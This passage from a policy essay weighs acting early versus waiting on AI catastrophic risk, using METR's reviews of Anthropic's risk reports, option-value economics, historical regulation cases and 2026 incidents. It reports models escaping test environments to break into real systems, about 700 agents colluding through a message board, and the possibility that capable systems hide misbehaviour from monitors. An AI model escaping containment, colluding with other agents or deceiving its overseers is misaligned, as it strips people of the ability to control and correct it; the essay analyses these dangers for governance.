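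The trial's result also becomes outdated quickly. At a doubling time of four months, the time horizon of the best models on METR's tasks would have grown about twentyfold between mid-2025 and December 2026. A regulator should not apply the reassuring result to newer models without repeating the trial, even though a time horizon twenty times as long does not make them twenty times as helpful in a laboratory. Since laboratory trials take months, regulators may have to rely on quicker tests and use occasional trials to check those tests.

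### METR's review of a "low" risk

Developers now publish their own assessments of catastrophic risk, but usually in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, calls severe and pervasive hidden misalignment "very unlikely" and the expected harm from known misalignment "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low" in February. The change in wording shows that the company thought the risk had grown, but not whether it had doubled or increased a hundredfold.

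In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

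METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement, because if the risk is low because the models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, it could rise with the next model even if the safeguards stay the same. METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

The filters in The Next Web's headline illustrate the kind of error that Ord and colleagues had in mind. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but the filters did not run on chats with contractors until April 2026. Any risk estimate made during those eleven months that assumed the filters covered all use would have started from a false premise, even if the rest of the calculation was good.

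METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the danger of AI systems automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even with extensive private data, METR could not say for certain whether the models had crossed this threshold, which is meant to trigger more caution.

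### How precise an estimate each position needs

Supporters of precaution who ask for inexpensive measures need to show only that a catastrophe could plausibly happen and that its probability is not negligible. The panel's estimates support both claims but don't prove them. Supporters need more precise estimates if they want developers to prove safety to a numerical standard. If a safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent when it is wrong, the argument cannot on its own show that the risk is below about 1 in 100,000. A government that required developers to show a risk of 1 in a billion would in effect be banning the model.

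How precisely a cost-benefit analysis must estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe depends on the policy being considered. If each life is valued at $10 million, a disaster that killed a million people would be a loss of $10 trillion. A testing programme that costs $200 million a year and cuts the risk of such a disaster by a tenth is worthwhile if the yearly risk is above 0.02 percent. A ban that costs $500 billion a year and cuts the risk by nine-tenths is worthwhile only if the yearly risk is above about 5.6 percent. An official who thinks the yearly risk is between 0.05 and 2 percent can therefore approve the testing and reject the ban without narrowing that range. The official needs a better estimate only for policies whose break-even risk falls within the range.

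People who prefer to wait often say that the probability of an AI catastrophe is unknowable. They hardly need an estimate to argue for resilience, since better hospitals and safer software are useful anyway, but they do need one to argue against restrictions, because that argument assumes that little will go badly wrong during the wait. According to the panel's figures, a catastrophe by 2030 is about twelve times more likely if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow, so waiting is much easier to defend if they can also show that progress will be slow.

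Adaptive rules depend more on accurate measurements of what models can do than on a probability of catastrophe. Measuring capabilities is easier than estimating that probability, because testers can repeat a measurement and find out when they were wrong. METR's second review suggests that measurement is still hard near a threshold, where precision matters most. This is a reason to make the buffer in Karnofsky's if-then rule wide.

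## Whether it is worse to act too early or too late

Two regulators can agree that an AI catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening and still disagree about whether to act this year. One expects smaller accidents or alarming test results to come first and leave time to write a rule. The other expects the catastrophe itself to be the first clear sign of danger. If a usable warning comes first, waiting does little harm and the eventual rule will rest on better evidence. If none comes, waiting only leaves people unprotected for longer. The decision also depends on how hard it would be to undo the effects of acting too early or too late, a question economists have studied for fifty years.

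### Lasting harm and lasting rules

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible projects, such as building on wild land. The economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. All three concluded that a society should be more reluctant to start such a project if it expects to learn more about the consequences later.

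An example adapted from the OECD's *Quasi-option value* shows why. A forest has an even chance of containing valuable genetic information. Clearing it at once is worth 200. Keeping it for good is worth 320 if it contains the information and 60 if it does not, or 190 on average. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. An official who had to decide today would therefore clear it. An official who could wait for scientists to study the forest would keep it if they found the information and clear it if they did not, which is worth 230 on average. The extra 30 is the option value of waiting. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, stressed that the option to postpone is valuable only because the decision-maker learns something while waiting.

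Rinehart used this theory to argue for delaying the law, but it can also support delaying a model's release, because a policy can involve two kinds of irreversibility. These "work in opposite directions", as Pindyck (1998) put it in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. A power company that installs filters cannot get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason for the government to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the air for decades, which is a reason to act before the evidence is complete.

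Pindyck calculated how strong the reason to wait can be. In his simplest model, the harm from each unit of pollution changes unpredictably, and the government can pay once to end emissions for good. It should wait until the harm is γ/(γ − 1) times the level at which an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve the policy, where γ falls as uncertainty grows. With an interest rate of 4 percent, and harm that has no trend but typically varies by 20 percent a year, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the harm is twice as large as the ordinary analysis requires. But officials in this model always know how much harm the pollution is doing, and that harm changes gradually, whereas officials watching for an AI catastrophe have no such measure.

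The economist Charles Sims counts "political inflexibility" among the sunk costs that favour waiting, and notes that these costs often affect policy more than irreversible environmental damage does. Sims and Finnoff (2014), in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, found that when sunk costs and irreversible damage are both present, policy depends on two thresholds, one environmental and one economic. This supports the worry that laws can outlast the reasons for them. Whether it carries over to AI depends on the size of the harm, since a permanent loss of control would be far worse than a statute that Congress takes twenty years to repeal.

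### Adopting AI gradually while learning

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to AI. In its model economy, each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. At first, nobody knows whether the new technology is dangerous. If a disaster happens, it damages the sectors that have switched, and some of them cannot switch back. The damage is greater if the technology is more capable by then.

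In their example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology will cause a disaster, which would come after 20 years on average. Every quiet year makes a disaster look less likely. By Bayes' rule, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8 percent after 20 quiet years and about 3 percent after 40. A sector should switch when:

one year's gain > μ × λ × η × the lasting loss if it cannot switch back

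Here μ is the current chance that a disaster will ever come, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. At the start, these are 0.2, 0.05 and 0.5, so a year's gain must exceed 0.5 percent of the lasting loss. After 40 years without a disaster, this threshold falls to about 0.08 percent. The least dangerous sectors therefore switch first and the others follow.

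Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that a disaster would cost each affected sector between one and five times its output. If the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, the best path to full adoption takes about 40 years, compared with almost 60 if it adds 1.8 points. A faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage if it goes wrong, and because a short delay gives up only a small part of its total benefit, most of which comes later.

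Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too quickly because they would bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until society has learned more.

They warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions. For instance, faster improvement is a reason to adopt the technology sooner in sectors where a disaster would cost less than the technology produces. The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and no government could now impose them on AI as a timetable.

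A more serious limitation for catastrophic risk is that the model's only evidence about the risk is whether a disaster has happened. It includes no near misses, and years without a disaster count as evidence of safety even though the technology keeps changing. If AI becomes dangerous only above some level of ability, twenty years without a disaster from weaker systems are poor evidence that stronger ones are safe.

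Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about AI's dangers over time, whether or not anyone uses it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, found the same assumption in Arrow and Fisher's work and called it "independent learning". The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumed instead that harms appear only when people use AI, so slower adoption also means slower learning.

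Suppose that using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, that harmful AI also does damage of 4 per period, and that the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. If there is a 30 percent chance that AI is harmful, using it everywhere brings an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period, but it also reveals whether AI is harmful. If people can stop using harmful AI, the second period is worth 0.63 on average, so in Gans's model it is better to adopt AI everywhere immediately. If they cannot stop, it is better not to adopt it at all.

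Gans was mainly concerned with harms such as job losses and misinformation, which societies have faced before. Learning by use makes sense for those harms because people can see them early and respond. It makes much less sense for a catastrophe, because people might not discover the danger until widespread use had already caused the catastrophe.

### What a warning is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice between acting now and waiting depends on warnings. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening and would cost 10,000 units of money. A safety rule costs 20 units and halves that chance. Acting now has an expected cost of 70 units, 20 for the rule and 50 for the remaining risk. Waiting has an expected cost of 100 units if no warning ever comes.

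Let w be the chance that, if the danger is real, a warning comes in time for the government to apply the same rule and halve the harm. The rule then costs 20 and leaves 5,000 of harm, which saves 4,980 compared with doing nothing. Because the danger has only a 1 percent chance of being real, the expected cost of waiting is 100 − 49.8w. Acting now is cheaper if w is below about 60 percent.

Waiting can be the better choice because the government pays for the rule only if the rule turns out to be needed. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

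| Assumption changed | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting | Act now if w is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 100 − 49.8w | 60% |
| The early rule entrenches errors costing 10 | 80 | 100 − 49.8w | 40% |
| The early rule cuts the chance by only a third | 86.7 | 100 − 49.8w | 27% |
| The late rule cuts the harm by only a quarter | 70 | 100 − 24.8w | Any value |
| False alarms are 50% likely when there is no danger | 70 | 109.9 − 49.8w | 80% |
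| The catastrophe has a 0.3% chance | 35 | 30 − 14.9w | Never |
| The catastrophe has a 5% chance | 270 | 500 − 249w | 92% |

Critics of early rules usually argue that the rules will be badly designed or hard to remove. Either problem greatly lowers how likely a warning must be for waiting to be better, but acting early is still better if a warning is unlikely enough. Supporters of early rules often argue that late rules work badly because companies have already built their products and attackers already have the models. If a late rule is only half as effective as an early one, acting early is better even if a warning is certain.

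The choice also depends on how likely the catastrophe is. At 0.3 percent, this rule is too expensive even if no warning ever comes. At 5 percent, a government should wait only if it is almost sure of getting a warning.

A government can also try to raise w. Suppose w is 40 percent, so waiting costs about 80. If inspections and incident reporting cost 2 and raise w to 70 percent, the total cost of waiting falls to about 67, which is less than the cost of adopting the full rule at once. The result depends on the numbers, but it explains why people who disagree about strict rules can often agree on reporting duties.

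### Encryption, recombinant DNA and thalidomide

In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export. Officials feared that foreign governments and criminals would use it to hide their communications. Companies could generally export only products with short keys, often 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997 a graduate student used a network of university computers to find one such key in three and a half hours.

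In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan count these controls among the failures of extraordinary government intervention. The government also proposed giving itself secret access to private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action had undone most of the restrictions by 2000. Strong encryption then became the basis of online banking and shopping.

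The controls are an example of the entrenched error in the illustration, because they continued to do damage for about fifteen years after the government lifted them. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys once made for export, which attackers could exploit. The officials' fear had some basis, since criminals do use encryption, but the rule made ordinary users less safe.

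Recombinant DNA research is the best case for acting early. In 1974 a group of leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the modified organisms might cause disease. At a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 1975, scientists agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments that might be more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into guidelines in 1976 and banned some experiments. Researchers then tested for the feared dangers, for example by checking whether bacteria carrying a virus's DNA could infect mice. The results were reassuring. The institutes began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

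The guidelines were easy to relax partly because they were conditions attached to research grants. Congress considered several bills on the subject but passed none, so officials could revise the guidelines without a vote. Biologists also wanted the restrictions to end, which gave them a reason to produce the evidence. AI developers have the same incentive if stricter rules apply until they show that a system is safe. However, their evidence will be harder to trust because a model, unlike bacteria, may behave differently when it is being tested.

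Most countries acted on thalidomide after it had done harm. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. By the time the company withdrew it in November 1961, it had caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 children worldwide. The disaster revived a drug bill that had been stuck in the US Congress, and in October 1962 Congress passed a law requiring drug companies to prove that new drugs worked and to get explicit approval before selling them.

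The United States escaped most of the harm because it already had a weaker law, from 1938. Under that law, a company had to submit safety evidence but could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, the official reviewing thalidomide, repeatedly asked for more evidence, partly because of reports that it damaged nerves. Because the law let her hold the drug back while she had doubts, those reports also helped protect people from birth defects she did not know about.

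The three cases show that the harm from acting too early depends on how easily officials can correct the mistake. The guidelines on recombinant DNA were stricter than necessary for a few years, but the encryption controls left weaknesses that lasted for decades. Thalidomide shows how much harm can happen before people recognise a warning, even when the victims survive and doctors can trace the cause. Because the cases were chosen for their contrasts, they cannot show how often governments act too early or too late.

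### The warnings of summer 2026

In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases of models entering real outside systems during tests. On 16 July, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face reported an unusually automated cyberattack. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). The models had broken out of the test environment while OpenAI was testing their ability to exploit vulnerable software. The breach was serious, but its immediate consequences were limited, and many people called it a "warning shot".

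Other disclosures followed. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, September 2026). It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta confirmed a similar case in August, as did Google in September.

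Earlier warnings had gone unused. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The investigation found that around 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI was supposed to be running separately, had communicated through a message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. A team at OpenAI had noticed an agent using the board in late May, about seven weeks before Hugging Face reported the attack. On 26 August, OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a detailed account that covers the gaps in its monitoring and its plans to improve security.

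So w is the chance that a sign of danger appears, someone recognises it, they tell a person with the power to act, and that person acts in time. If each of the last three steps has an 80 percent chance of success, w is at most about 51 percent, which is below the 60 percent threshold in the basic illustration.

Governments responded at different speeds:

| Date in 2026 | Government action | Days after OpenAI's disclosure |
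|---|---|---|
| 23 July | The White House was monitoring the incident | 2 |
| 2 August | The EU's powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models took effect | 12 |
| 4 September | The European Commission's president met senior officials to discuss AI | 45 |
| 29 September | President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord | 70 |
| 3 December | The White House announced the accord's first deadlines | 135 |

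*White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) reported the first of these responses. The FBI declined to comment on the case the same day, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026).

These steps followed the break-ins, but the break-ins may not have caused them. The EU had set the August date two years earlier. The accord is more likely to be connected, because it covers such break-ins, but there were other pressures too. By October the European Commission was formally questioning OpenAI and Anthropic under powers it already had.

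Parekh reports that Representative Ted Lieu filed a bill after the Hugging Face attack that would require a way to shut AI systems down, but could not get enough support. OpenAI acted faster than any legislature and had paused training twice by late September. Between OpenAI's disclosure and the December announcement, the US government produced a voluntary agreement and set some dates. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon of the best models would have more than doubled over the same period.

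Existing law was also a poor fit. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that American hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. Congress may have to change it. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found lawmakers and legal experts debating whether to rely on hacking law, consumer protection rules or a new statute. Officials get less use from a warning when they must first work out whether anyone broke the law.

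An earlier warning in 2026 came from what a model could do, before it had harmed anyone. In the spring, Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model could find thousands of weaknesses in critical software. President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of frontier AI on 2 June, roughly two months after Anthropic first warned about the model. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) links the renewed interest in regulation partly to Mythos. It also reports a privacy strategist's observation that the biggest event is not always the one that leads to new rules, because timing, public pressure and media coverage matter too. If so, a clear warning may still be ignored because there is bigger news that week.

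Warnings can also prompt the wrong rule. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argued that self-serving hype about AI "going rogue" was steering regulators toward the wrong fixes. This is a fair objection to hurried laws about shutdown switches, which would do little if nobody noticed that an agent had escaped. It is weaker against better monitoring and containment, which would have been useful whether the models or the people running the tests were mainly at fault.

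### Which catastrophes would give a warning

The events of 2026 are encouraging about one kind of danger, cyberattacks by AI agents. These attacks are frequent, most do limited damage, and the victims have reasons to investigate. A catastrophic attack would probably follow many smaller ones. A government that dealt promptly with the smaller ones might reasonably wait before adopting its most expensive rules on hacking.

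A biological attack might come with much less notice, because the harm can rise suddenly. If each person who catches a disease infects 0.9 others on average, an outbreak that starts with one case will end after about ten cases. If each infects 1.1 others and nobody intervenes, the disease could eventually reach more than a sixth of the population. A small improvement in a pathogen could therefore turn a local outbreak into a pandemic, and the first group to make that improvement might have no known failed attempts. Officials would have to get their warning from tests of what models can do. If-then rules are designed to use such tests, although the results are often ambiguous.

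A stolen model might also give no warning. The thief would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might not discover the theft until someone used the model.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, recommends matching the response to the time available. Governments should concentrate on containing harms that are frequent and spread quickly, and can monitor and adjust when effects build up slowly. If the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers should test for dangerous abilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down. This approach is more useful than a general preference for early or late action because it lets a government wait on one danger and act at once on another.

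It also requires a way of collecting warnings. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* recommends that governments track a few indicators, such as how long AI can work without supervision, and tie them to decision points. It also suggests asking anyone who proposes a policy what evidence would change their mind, and whether they expect that evidence to arrive before it is too late to act. People who want to wait and people who want strict rules now should both be able to answer.

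Loss of control is the hardest case. Some early signs are likely, because weak systems misbehave clumsily, as several did in 2026. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. But a more capable system that tried to avoid correction might hide what it was doing, so warnings could become rarer as the danger grew. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each quiet year makes people more confident that no disaster is coming. But if a system can deceive its monitors, a quiet year could mean either that developers have fixed the problem or that the system has learned to hide it.
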